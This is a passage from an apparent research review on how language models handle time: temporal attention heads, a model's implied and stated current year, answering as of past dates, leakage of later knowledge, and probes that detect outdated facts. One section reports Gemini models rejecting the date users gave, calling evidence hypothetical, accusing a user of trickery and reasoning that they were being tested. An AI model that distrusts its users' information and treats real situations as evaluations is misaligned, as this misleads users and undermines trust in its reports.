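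This would explain all the results in the table. Heads that extract the subject's club would be among the relation-sensitive ones, and removing their contribution would remove the club that the year had already selected. The time-sensitive heads may draw little from the subject. Niwa and colleagues chose random heads whose contributions were similar in size to those of the relation-sensitive heads, but they matched the time-sensitive heads only by number in each layer. That could be why removing time-sensitive heads did even less damage than removing random ones.

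The figure of 52 to 67% is also weaker evidence about time than it may seem. Removing the subject's contribution to so many heads probably keeps much of the necessary information about the subject from reaching the last token. The measure counts every prompt on which the correct answer is no longer ranked first, whether its replacement is the answer for another year or something unrelated. A similar intervention might change the top answer just as often on prompts with no year, such as "The capital of France is".

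The two findings are therefore compatible, but nobody has yet tested whether temporal heads carry the year along either route. Park and colleagues name two candidates in Llama 3 8B, head 15 in layer 18 and head 26 in layer 23, though they used less detailed circuits to find them. Researchers could check whether removing similar heads from the closely related Llama 3.1 8B weakens the subject route, the direct route or both.

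### Chat models that seem to bypass the subject

A third patching experiment gave a different result for the subject's role. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that differed only in the year and had different office-holders, coaches or owners as their answers. They copied the hidden state at one position and layer from the run for the first year into the run for the second. The table shows the highest recovery at any layer for the last token of the entity (the country, team or company) and for the last token of the prompt.

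| Chat model | Pairs tested | Entity | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 93 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 133 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 33 | 0.01 | 0.86 |

In Llama 2 and Mistral, replacing the entity's state is enough to switch the answer almost completely. It has almost no effect in the other four models, and Elbadry and colleagues conclude that these models gather information about time at the last token instead.

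The high values for the last token are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they all occur at the model's final layer, where the last token's state already contains nearly everything that determines the output. Copying that state should restore the answer in almost any transformer, however information about the year reached it. The entity column is more informative because it shows that the last four models don't depend on the entity's state for the year in these prompts.

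Elbadry and colleagues attribute the difference to chat templates, the fixed text that developers wrap around each message. The templates for Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma place a header of four to six tokens between the user's question and the model's answer. They propose that the model uses these tokens to collect information about the year. The templates for Llama 2 and Mistral lack this header, and these two models behave more like models that only continue a text.

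Niwa and colleagues' results give this some support. On plain sentences with no chat template, patching the subject had a clear effect in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with recoveries of 0.37 and 0.30 even when no later token had access to the year. The chat versions of the same two models score about 0.01 in Elbadry and colleagues' test. Further training alone doesn't seem to remove the subject route, because the DeepSeek model also had a recovery of 0.24 on plain sentences.

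But the header can explain only part of the process, because it comes after the question and can't change the state at the entity. If that state contains the answer for the right year when the prompt is a plain sentence, it probably also does when a header follows. The header could change only whether later tokens use that state, and it is unclear why a few extra tokens would reduce the state's contribution from roughly a third of the effect to almost nothing.

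The four models with headers are also newer than the other two and had different training. Elbadry and colleagues ran each model only with its own template, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the template from that of the training. Running the same chat model with and without its header would isolate the template's effect. Until someone does that, the template is a reasonable hypothesis, but the safer conclusion is that the route varies between models and prompt formats.

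In Elbadry and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2, replacing the state at the year token still switched the answer completely at layer 15, but had less than 5% of that effect from layer 19 onwards. Most of the information about the year must therefore move to other tokens between these layers. Park and colleagues found two temporal heads in the same chat model, in layers 15 and 18, which are both in this range. This may be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if those heads help to move information about the year to the subject.

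### Intervals or separate associations

Niwa and colleagues included only facts that a model already answered correctly for different years, so their experiments explain how recall succeeds but not why models so often fail on less familiar facts. They also used only English, only years as time anchors and only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Smaller models recalled too few changing facts, and larger ones needed too much computation because the interventions require about 150 times as much as an ordinary prediction.

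The position of the year also matters. In "Cristiano Ronaldo's club in 2010 was", the year comes after the name, so the subject route can't operate in the form that Niwa and colleagues describe. Govindan and colleagues tested questions with the year at the end and found that suppressing the shared year features was about as damaging as when the year came first. This suggests that the features matter in either order, but it doesn't show which tokens carry the year to the answer when the subject comes first.

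For the facts and prompts in these studies, it is no longer plausible that the model relies only on undated associations, because the year changes its answer through identifiable paths and most of the year's effect at the subject is specific to that subject. But the model could store either the dates when Ronaldo joined and left Real Madrid or a separate association for each year. Both would make the state at "Ronaldo" favour Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. Both could also produce the patching results, because Niwa and colleagues always compare years with different answers. None of these studies has identified a start date, an end date or a step that compares the prompt's year with those dates.

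Park and colleagues found that the probability of wrong answers about South Korean presidents rose around 2002 to 2003 and 2007 to 2008, when the office changed hands. Vague boundaries between terms would produce this pattern, but so would the timing of the handovers. Both new presidents took office in February, so "In 2003" and "In 2008" each have two correct answers.

Govindan and colleagues' features suggest a third possibility, between a list of years and an exact interval. A model might link Real Madrid to one feature that is active for a run of neighbouring years. Many facts would share that feature, so the edges of the run would not necessarily match the date of Ronaldo's transfer. The model would then be right for most years but unreliable near the boundaries, which is roughly how models behave on TimeStress. This is speculative, since nobody has shown that such features select the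 answers to questions about particular people.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by trying to change when a fact ends in the model. If a model stores the end of Ronaldo's time at Real Madrid as a date, a single change to its hidden states or weights should be able to move that date from 2018 to 2016. This would change the answers for both 2016 and 2017 but not for 2012. If the model has only separate associations, each year would need its own edit. The existing experiments change the year in the question, so they show how a model uses the year it is given but not how it stores the fact.

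## Whether models have one consistent sense of the present

Nearly all the experiments on temporal anchors put a year in the prompt, but people who use chatbots rarely include one. They ask "Who does Ronaldo play for?", and the right answer depends on the current date, which the question leaves out. A model with exact dates for all his transfers would still need a value for the current date to determine the answer.

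That value could come from the operator's instructions, if they include the date, or from a default year that the model picked up in training. A model might also use no date and name whichever club its training text mentions most. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the default year in two ways.

### The year implied by verb tenses

Given "In 1960 there", a language model almost always continues with "was" or "were". If the year is far enough in the future, it prefers "is", "are" or "will". The associative current year is the first year at which the preference switches:

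associative current year = min { *y* : P(was, were | *y*) < P(is, are, will | *y*) }

Present and future verbs count together because English doesn't separate them cleanly. "In 2025 there is" could describe the present or introduce an election scheduled for later that year. The five verbs receive more than 90% of the probability on average in each of the 13 base models tested, so the definition ignores very little.

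The switch falls close to the training cutoff. On average, the associative year is off from the cutoff year by 0.85 years. An older method, by Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues, measures how well a model predicts different dated versions of the same Wikipedia articles and picks the date whose versions have the lowest perplexity, meaning the model predicts them best. That method is off by 2.71 years.

That comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. Eight of the 13 models have a cutoff in 2023, so a rule that always answered "2023" would miss by only 1.15 years on average. The associative year also moves with the cutoff, which is more convincing evidence. The five models whose data ended in September 2020 give 2019 or 2020, and the eight later models give 2021 to 2024. Adding a month to the prompt lowers the average error to 0.75 years. Over half of the remaining error comes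 from OLMo 2 7B, which switches tense only in January 2029. The other twelve models miss by less than five months on average.

The training data for OLMo 2 is public, so van Adrichem and colleagues could check where the year comes from. They built two simple models from word counts. One counts the verbs that directly follow "In [year] there", and the other counts every sentence that contains both "in [year]" and one of the five verbs. OLMo 2 trains first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, more selective one. Between these stages, the year implied by the exact phrase moves from 2020 to 2024, and the year implied by the looser count moves from 2017 to 2023. The language models move in the same direction, from 2021 to 2023 for the 1B version and from 2022 to 2024 for the 7B version. Word counts can therefore reproduce much of this behaviour.

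The result also holds for several other sentence openings. It is less clear when the verb comes before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in 2015". For this word order, the researchers compared the probabilities of whole sentences. The past and present versions both became more likely as the year approached the cutoff, then dropped sharply at the cutoff. The researchers count this as the same shift, but a drop in both tenses may only reflect how rarely the training text mentions later years.

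### One direction for past and future

To find out how OLMo 2 7B chooses a tense, van Adrichem and colleagues searched for a single direction in its hidden states that controls the choice. Take the prompts "In 1950, there" and "In 2300, there". At the last token of the year, the method replaces only the part of the first hidden state that lies along a direction *u* of length 1:

*h*′(1950) = *h*(1950) + [*u*·*h*(2300) − *u*·*h*(1950)] *u*

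Training adjusts *u* until the 1950 prompt takes on the tense of the 2300 prompt as often as possible. The researchers then test the direction on new pairs of years between 1000 and 4000. They find a direction that works in layers 4 to 22.

A random direction produced the expected tense in 14% of pairs, which is the share of pairs where both years take the same tense. Searching for a direction in a network with random weights produced the expected tense in 0% of pairs. Learned directions can act through pathways that a model doesn't normally use, but a cruder test provides supporting evidence. Switching off parts of the network affected tense most in the early layers at the year and in the late layers at the final token.

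The direction encodes something narrower than the current year. Swapping in the state from a phrase like "In summary" mostly failed. Swapping in the state from a number in a sum, such as the 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is", worked more than 90% of the time in five early layers and less and less often in later ones. The early layers may therefore encode something about four-digit numbers in general, which later layers make specific to dates.

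In either case, the swap changes whether a particular year counts as past or future. As with Ronaldo's clubs, the result is ambiguous. The model could store a value like 2023 and compare other years with it, or it could link 1950 to "was" and 2300 to "will" separately.

### The year a model states

The declarative current year is the average of the years a model gives in response to ten prompts, rounded to a whole number. Post-trained models get questions such as "As of today, what is the year?", while base models get text to continue, such as "Today, the year is".

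Base models are inconsistent about what year it is. At the end of pre-training, OLMo 2 1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and its top answer had an average probability of about 6%. After supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, its answer was always 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data, with an average probability of 60%.

Van Adrichem and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still favored one year, 2021, but with a probability of only 19%. When they instead shifted all the years in the data by a fixed amount, the year the model gave shifted with them. So learning to follow instructions is enough to make the model give a consistent, fairly recent year, and the dates in the fine-tuning data determine which one.

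The researchers also looked for the parts of OLMo 2 7B that produce the stated year. They switched off attention or MLP updates in five neighbouring layers at a time, using four kinds of prompt. The prompts asked for either today's date or the current year, as either a question or a label for the model to complete. The important token positions were fairly consistent within each kind of prompt but differed between kinds. The first token often mattered most even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because transformers tend to direct spare attention there.

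They conclude that the declarative year has no consistent pathway and doesn't share the associative year's mechanism. The evidence for separate mechanisms is suggestive, but this test would show a difference between the two tasks anyway, because the model has to read the year at its position in "In 1960 there", while "What is the current year?" contains no year. Both tasks could still use some of the same information in the weights, which a comparison of the important prompt positions might not detect.

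### Trying to change both years

If one representation of the present lay behind both measures, changing it should move both. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three methods on versions of OLMo 2 1B:

- They put "The current year is [target]" in the system prompt, the operator's instructions that come before the conversation. They had fine-tuned this version with a system prompt giving the year as 2023.
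- They fine-tuned on data with every year shifted.
- They edited the weights directly, using one method designed to change a single fact (the stated year) and another that changes many associations at once (the links between years and tenses).

Each cell below gives the declarative year, then the associative year.

| Target | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit to stated year | Edit to tenses |
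|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2022 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2023 | 2023, 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2022 | 2023, 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2022 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029, 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2029, 2022 | 2023, 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041, 2024 | 2041, 2040 | 2041, 2020 | 2023, 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058, 2030 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
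| 2223 | 2223, 2023 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

The system prompt set the declarative year to the exact target for 94.6% of the 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, but it did so for the associative year for only 1.7%, or about six target years. The associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could match only targets in that range. Without the special fine-tuning, the rates were 50.7% for the declarative year and 1.4% for the associative year.

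Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the associative year partway to future targets, reaching 2050 for a target of 2058, but never moved it before 2020. Only the edit to tenses moved the associative year across the whole range, and it left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

That edit also gives some evidence about how the model stores the boundary. The researchers trained the edit on 80% of the years between the old boundary and the new one, plus 45 other years, so in effect it rewrote the tense for most of the years in between. If the model stored the present as a single value, a much smaller change should be able to move the boundary, but nobody has found one.

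The pattern is less regular in other models. The table shows the share of the same 351 target years for which a system prompt produced an exact match.

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 29% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 35% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 1% |
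| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53% |

Size doesn't explain these differences. Gemma 3 4B's associative year followed the prompt more often than its declarative year did, so the stated year isn't always easier to change. The largest Qwen model's tenses matched the target exactly more than half the time, with no credit for near misses. The two years clearly differ in all but a few of these models, but the claim that tenses resist prompting fits the small OLMo models much better than Qwen3.5 27B.

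### Whether a tense preference is a belief about the present

Someone who believes it is 2023 uses the past tense for 2019. The belief also affects much else, such as which Olympics they call the latest, and it changes if they see a calendar showing a different year.

Van Adrichem and colleagues ran a similar test with 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics and the latest winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. The base OLMo 2 models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for only 4% of prompts and an outdated but once correct answer for 81%. So a model can write about 2022 in the past tense and still name an Olympics from many years earlier as the most recent. This is the averaging problem again, since mentions of older winners have had longer to accumulate in the training text. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the prompts and gave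 a current answer to 25%.

These models don't seem to use their tense preference to choose the latest fact. Word counts also reproduce the preference fairly well, so it seems better described as a writing habit than a belief, at least for OLMo 2.

The prompting experiment is weaker evidence for this view than it might appear. "In 2005 there" is a fragment that could come from any document, including one written at a different date from the one in the system prompt. Most of the target dates were also plainly false. A model trained on a vast amount of text about 2005 can reasonably continue with "was" even when the system prompt gives the date as 1988. In deployment, by contrast, the real date is usually a few years after the training cutoff. Only the 2029 target in the table resembles this situation, and for that target the system prompt moved both years correctly.

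### Answering as of an earlier date

Another way to test for a single "now" is to ask a model to answer as though it were some earlier date. If one setting determined which facts the model could use, changing it would hide everything later. Economists and forecasters would find this useful, because they want to test predictions on events whose outcomes are known. (A model trained only on earlier text would have nothing to hide, but such models are expensive to build.)

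Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B that their memory ended in a certain year. They used three kinds of question:

| Kind | Number | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that changed | 675 | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| Words with new meanings | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean, as of 2010? | 70.0% |
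| Indirect consequences | 689 | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

The right answer to the last example is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games until 2021. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to infer that the 2021 date depends on an event after 2018. Models that reason before answering did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70 to 72% of them, compared with 13 to 15% for DeepSeek-V3.

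The scoring is lenient, however. For facts and consequences, a model succeeds if the instruction changes its answer. For words, it succeeds if the instruction moves its definition closer to the old meaning, even if the definition still mostly reflects the new one.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve on these results by having the model write a short sentence before it answers. In Self-Recall, the model restates its cutoff, and in Question-Recall, it lists relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. For the indirect questions, they used a stricter score that required the correct answer for the earlier date. Self-Recall followed by Question-Recall raised GPT-4o's strict score from 51% to 66% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 39% to 59%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning instead cut GPT-4o's score to 25%, perhaps because writing out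 the steps brought up later events.

These gains are hard to compare with the earlier results. With the same basic prompt and the same lenient scoring, GPT-4o succeeded on 57% of the indirect questions in Asai and colleagues' experiments but 14% in Gao and colleagues'. This 43-point difference is about twice the largest gain from any kind of recall. Part of it may arise because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff.

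Asai and colleagues also built a test from 900 historical events. They set the cutoff zero to nine years before each event and asked Llama 3.3 70B whether the event had ever occurred. The combined prompt raised the average success rate from 72% to 90%. But the correct answer was always "No", so a prompt that merely made the model say "No" more often would also raise the score. Asking about events from before the cutoff would show whether this happened.

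### Leakage near the cutoff

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, define temporal leakage as using information from after the stated date when the prompt forbids it. For their single-event questions, they first check that the model can recall the later fact, since it can't leak a fact it never learned. In one task, the model must give the exact date of a disaster, election or sports result when the stated date is a week, a month or a year before the event. The table shows how often the models gave the true date at each distance.

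| Model | Prompt gives only the date | Prompt also forbids later information | Model then checks its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67%, 34%, 12% | 38%, 10%, 4% | 34%, 22%, 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60%, 35%, 28% | 27%, 5%, 2% | 3%, 4%, 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97%, 97%, 86% | 98%, 94%, 72% | 20%, 7%, 4% |

A model that compared a stored date with the cutoff would do equally well at any distance from it. The steep fall in leakage for GPT-4o and Claude suggests that their boundary between past and future is vague, much like the boundaries of validity periods in TimeStress. But the wording of the questions may also cause some of the leakage. Asking when an event "was" implies that it has already happened, so a model may reasonably treat the question as a request for just the date.

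Stock prices avoid this problem, because people can sensibly ask for a forecast. Liu and colleagues asked for the price of a large technology company's shares one year after the stated date, and counted an answer within 3% of the true price as a leak. GPT-4o leaked on 87% of these questions when the prompt gave only the date. Telling it not to use later information reduced this to 7%, but the average distance between its forecasts and human analysts' forecasts rose from 72 to 491. The instruction evidently stopped the model from giving the remembered price, but didn't get it to forecast sensibly from what people knew at the time.

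Newer models still leak on event dates, though less often. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built on the same questions, with cutoffs 1, 14 and 30 days before the event. GPT-5.4 leaked on 50%, 13% and 7% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 48%, 11% and 5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed between 41% and 44% at all three cutoffs.

Ding and colleagues also found that "Assume today is May 1, 2009" leads to more leakage than "Use only information available before May 1, 2009", and that either instruction works better before the question than after it. They argue that a stable understanding of the cutoff wouldn't depend on such details. The point about position is persuasive, but the two wordings don't ask for quite the same thing. Only the second tells the model what it may use. (Fine-tuning on critiques of leaked answers lowered one small model's average leakage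 on these questions from 77% to under 1%, although a model that always declined to answer would score 0%.)

Later knowledge can also influence an answer without appearing in it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Some had been resolved before every model's training cutoff and the rest after it. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. The models did much better on the earlier questions, whose outcomes they could have learned. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of the gap in scores.

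When models were told to reason under the cutoff, an audit of their written reasoning found no mention of later information in about 98% of cases, yet a gap remained. The gap was larger for models trained specifically to reason (0.097) than for the others (0.067), even though the reasoning models mentioned later information slightly less often.

Some of the remaining gap may not be leakage. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would forecast from January 2023. It would have to predict at least two years ahead for the later questions, which were resolved in 2025, but much less far ahead for the earlier ones. Human forecasters found the two sets almost equally hard, but they made their predictions in the first two weeks after each question opened, so they had current information.

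Another comparison by Li and colleagues largely avoids this problem. It uses questions resolved in the last quarter of 2024, which was before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on these questions, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have seen. Leakage therefore seems real, even if the 52% figure overstates it.

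### When deployed models reject the date

Deployed models usually have the opposite problem, because the real date is later than anything in their training data. In November 2025, for example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the model's replies denied that it was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, its pre-training data ran only through 2024 and it had no internet access at first. Its replies accused Karpathy of trickery, then apologised once it could look up current information.

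Users had reported similar behaviour from Gemini 2.5 that spring. In *Time craziness from the past*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes telling the model that it was 29 March 2025 and sending a screenshot of a phone as proof. The model still gave the date as May 2024 and called the screenshot hypothetical. In another post on the forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model attributed a date in 2025 to a faulty system clock. When the user challenged it, the model apologised, then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

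The missing date explains only some of these mistakes. One reply on the forum points out that language models need someone to tell them the date because they have no internal clock, but in these conversations someone did tell them. A model's sense of the present can evidently fall behind its training data. The developer Simon Willison, whom van Adrichem and colleagues cite, found that a Google image model placed December 2024 in the future even though its documented cutoff was June 2025.

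The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* gives examples from February 2026 in which Gemini 3 Pro had web search and a prompt stating the date. When the model was asked about the US vice president hosting a podcast, its reasoning treated the prompt's date, 12 February 2026, as further evidence that the search results were simulated and that it was being tested. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when a writer asked the same model to edit a nonfiction newsletter, its reasoning treated 2025 as a fictional setting.

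All of these cases involve Google's models, and people post such conversations because they are strange, so they don't show how often this happens. The final answers in the February examples were also nearly always reasonable. But the conversations show a failure that neither of van Adrichem and colleagues' measures would detect. Gemini could repeat the correct date, and might well have given it if asked for the year, while reasoning as if that date were part of a made-up scenario.

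## Whether models register that a fact may have expired

For a model whose training data ends in December 2019, Ronaldo's move from Juventus in 2021 made his club a drifted fact. When asked about it in March 2022, the model could still avoid a confident wrong answer if it registered any of the following:

- **Changeability:** a footballer's club is the kind of fact that changes.
- **Likely expiry:** more than two years have passed, so a 37-year-old forward has probably moved.
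- **Actual change:** he has left Juventus.

A model can learn from ordinary text about footballers that a player's club can change. To estimate whether a player has probably moved, it also needs the current date and some idea of how long players stay at a club. To register an actual move after its training cutoff, it needs information from after that date, which the training data shouldn't contain. Evidence of one of these signals is easy to mistake for evidence of another, because a detector of changeable facts will also pick out many facts that have changed.

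### Facts of a changeable kind

In 2024, Fierro and colleagues used MULAN, which covers 35 relations from Wikidata, to study how models handle facts that can change. Twelve of the relations are permanent with one answer (such as place of birth), ten are permanent with several answers (such as a country's neighbours), and thirteen are changeable (such as head coach). The second group is an important control because a model may be less confident whenever more than one answer fits, whether or not the answers change.

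The researchers tested six models with 7 billion parameters: LLaMA, Llama 2, Falcon and an instruction-tuned version of each. The average probability that Llama 2 gave to the first token of its answer was 0.55 for permanent facts with one answer, 0.41 for those with several and 0.28 for changeable facts. Having several answers therefore explains some of the drop in confidence on changeable facts, but probably not all of it.

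They then trained linear probes on hidden states from complete statements, using three relations of each kind, and tested the probes on relations left out of training. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on the words in the sentence templates.

| Changeable facts compared with | Probe accuracy | Accuracy from template words |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent facts with one answer | 0.85 to 0.89 | 0.64 |
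| Permanent facts with several answers | 0.74 to 0.88 | 0.60 |

The probes clearly beat the word classifier, but this comparison is less demanding than it looks. Sentences about a new relation contain many words the classifier has never seen, whereas a hidden state also reflects what those words mean. A probe could therefore learn to separate statements about jobs from statements about places, rather than changeable facts from permanent ones. The training relations would encourage this, since the changeable ones included head coach and head of government, while the permanent ones included place of birth and headquarters location.

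Fierro and colleagues also tested whether changeable facts are easier to update. They prompted models with "Imagine that" followed by a false statement, then asked about the same fact, using only facts that the model already answered correctly and confidently. Llama 2 gave the new answer for 73% of changeable facts, compared with 57% of permanent facts with one answer and 65% of those with several. Four of the six models showed this pattern. LLaMA was an exception, with 59% for changeable facts, 72% for permanent facts with one answer, and 65% for those with several. Alpaca, its instruction-tuned version, updated changeable facts about as often as permanent facts with several answers. Some samples were small (Falcon's had only 136 facts in total). The results suggest that most of these models treat changeable facts differently, but because the update was only a sentence in the prompt, they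 don't show that these facts are easier to change in the models' weights.

In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) criticise MULAN for treating twinned towns as permanent, since towns can end such arrangements. They collected 4,757 questions in seven languages, most of them from users of a chat assistant, and asked 12 models whether each answer would change. Random guessing would score 0.64 on their measure. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.88 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81, but two Phi-3 models did worse than chance, and a classifier based on MULAN's categories scored 0.34.

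The larger models can therefore recognise most questions whose answers can change, when asked to do so. Their confidence when answering is a much weaker indicator of whether the answer can change. Across the models, the correlation between changeability and uncertainty was only 0.17 to 0.35.

Changeability seems to affect when GPT-4o searches the web. In a sample of 400 questions, human labels of changeability and a trained classifier's predictions both correlated with searching at 0.66 or above, while no measure of uncertainty exceeded 0.36. However, OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o to search when a question's answer is changeable, which wouldn't require the model to estimate whether a particular answer had changed.

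### Predicting when a fact will expire

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, addressed likely expiry by training a separate, small model to predict how long a fact stays true. If *d* is the fact's duration and *m* is the time since the answering model's training, they compute

adjusted confidence = original confidence × P(*d* ≥ *m*)

Suppose a model is 80% confident in an answer it learned three years ago, and such facts have a 30% chance of lasting at least three years. Its adjusted confidence is then 24%.

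The test used 322 questions, 157 of which had different answers in 2018 and 2021. For a T5 model trained on the 2018 answers, the adjustment cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.27 to 0.13. Setting confidence to zero for exactly the answers that had changed cut it to 0.12. In another test, the system searched an updated copy of Wikipedia only when a change was at least 50% likely. It searched for 46% of questions and got 20.5% of all questions right, slightly better than when it searched for every question (19.6%) or none (17.4%).

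Zhang and Choi acknowledge that the formula ignores when a fact began. If coaches typically stay three years, one who was two years into the job at the cutoff will probably be gone a year later, while one appointed the week before the cutoff will probably still be there.

They also gave the questions to GPT-4, which declined to answer 95% of those whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers hadn't. If we treat declining as a detector of change, its AUROC is (0.95 + 0.21)/2 = 0.58. GPT-4 declined most questions of this type, but its refusals barely distinguished expired answers from current ones.

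### A probe for drifted facts

Elbadry and colleagues say that their probe detects actual change. They compiled 3,511 queries about 1,342 facts concerning heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners, with exact start and end dates from Wikidata. The queries cover the years 2010 to 2026. They tested six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

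The paper's formal definition of drift compares the answer at the training cutoff with the answer now, but the labelling rule in its appendix depends on the year in the query. It labels a query as drifted if whoever held the post in that year took office after the cutoff. If a model's data ends in September 2022 and a post changes hands only in 2025, the fact has drifted under the definition, but a query about 2023 is labelled "not drifted". The labelling rule is more useful here because the old answer is still right for 2023.

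The researchers sort answers into five main categories, illustrated here with answers from Llama 2.

| Category | Drifted? | Query | Llama 2's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | Chair of the Bank of England, 2014 | Carney | Carney |
| Anachronism | No | Owner of Dynabook, 2020 | Toshiba | Sharp |
| Stale recall | Yes | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026 | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
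| Formerly current | Yes | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024 | Wolf | Shapiro |
| Confabulation | Yes | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026 | Bilić | Jelavić |

Of the three drifted examples, only the Pennsylvania answer was right at the cutoff. Llama 2's answer was already wrong by then because Tuchel had left Paris. A confabulation is a name that doesn't match anyone recorded as having held the post.

The probe reads the hidden state *h* where the answer begins and computes a probability of drift, *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If *y* is 1 for a drifted query and 0 otherwise, training minimises the average over queries of

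−*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

plus a penalty *λ* Σ|*w*(*i*)|. The first expression penalises confident wrong predictions. The second pushes most of the weights to zero, so that the probe relies on relatively few dimensions. All queries about the same fact go into either the training set or the test set.

Drift can only occur in queries about years after the cutoff, so a probe could do well using only the year in the prompt. To limit this, Elbadry and colleagues train and test only on later years. In an earlier version of the paper, this restriction lowered the AUROC from 0.94–0.98 to 0.83–0.95. In the current version, they also choose the layer using only training facts, and the AUROC is 0.80–0.93.

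The year in the prompt remains informative even with the restriction, because more posts will have changed holders by 2026 than by 2023. But when the researchers removed dates and other time expressions from the test prompts, the average AUROC fell only from 0.92 to 0.88. Rewording the questions also made little difference. The probe therefore doesn't depend mainly on the year.

The probe also does not simply detect that the model has named a former office-holder. Llama 2 names one in both anachronisms and stale recall, yet the probe's average score was −5.7 for anachronisms and +4.1 for stale recall, where positive scores indicate drift. The other five models showed the same difference in sign.

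### Drift, error and uncertainty

Methods that measure correctness, uncertainty or consistency across repeated answers had average AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.56 for drift. Elbadry and colleagues explain this geometrically. They trained further probes for correctness and uncertainty and measured the angle between each pair of weight vectors:

cos(*w*₁, *w*₂) = *w*₁·*w*₂ / (‖*w*₁‖ ‖*w*₂‖)

The drift direction's cosine with each of the other two was within 0.08 of zero, the value for perpendicular directions. With a different penalty on the weights, it was within 0.14.

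However, two random directions in a space as large as Llama 2 7B's 4,096-dimensional hidden states are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016. The correctness and uncertainty directions are also nearly perpendicular (cosines of 0.05 to 0.15), even though the two probes' scores are clearly related, with correlations of −0.13 to −0.40. The angle between two probes is therefore weak evidence about whether the properties they detect are independent. The weak correlations between drift scores and the other scores, at most 0.20 in either direction, are more informative.

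The researchers also removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the hidden states. With these directions as the columns of a matrix *W*, the remaining state is

*h*′ = *h* − *W*(*W*ᵀ*W*)⁻¹*W*ᵀ*h*

Training a new drift probe on *h*′ changed its AUROC by at most 0.001. Removing ten directions for correctness or ten for uncertainty changed it by about 0.01 at most. So the drift probe isn't just using a correctness or uncertainty direction. But the ten-direction test is not very sensitive, since applying it to correctness and uncertainty changed the AUROC by no more than 0.02, even though the two are clearly related.

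Elbadry and colleagues conclude that methods based on correctness or uncertainty must be blind to drift. The low scores have another partial explanation, which is that the models also got many unchanged facts wrong. Suppose a model is wrong about every drifted fact and right about a share *q* of the unchanged ones. A perfect detector of wrong answers would then have an AUROC for drift of

*q* + (1 − *q*)/2 = (1 + *q*)/2

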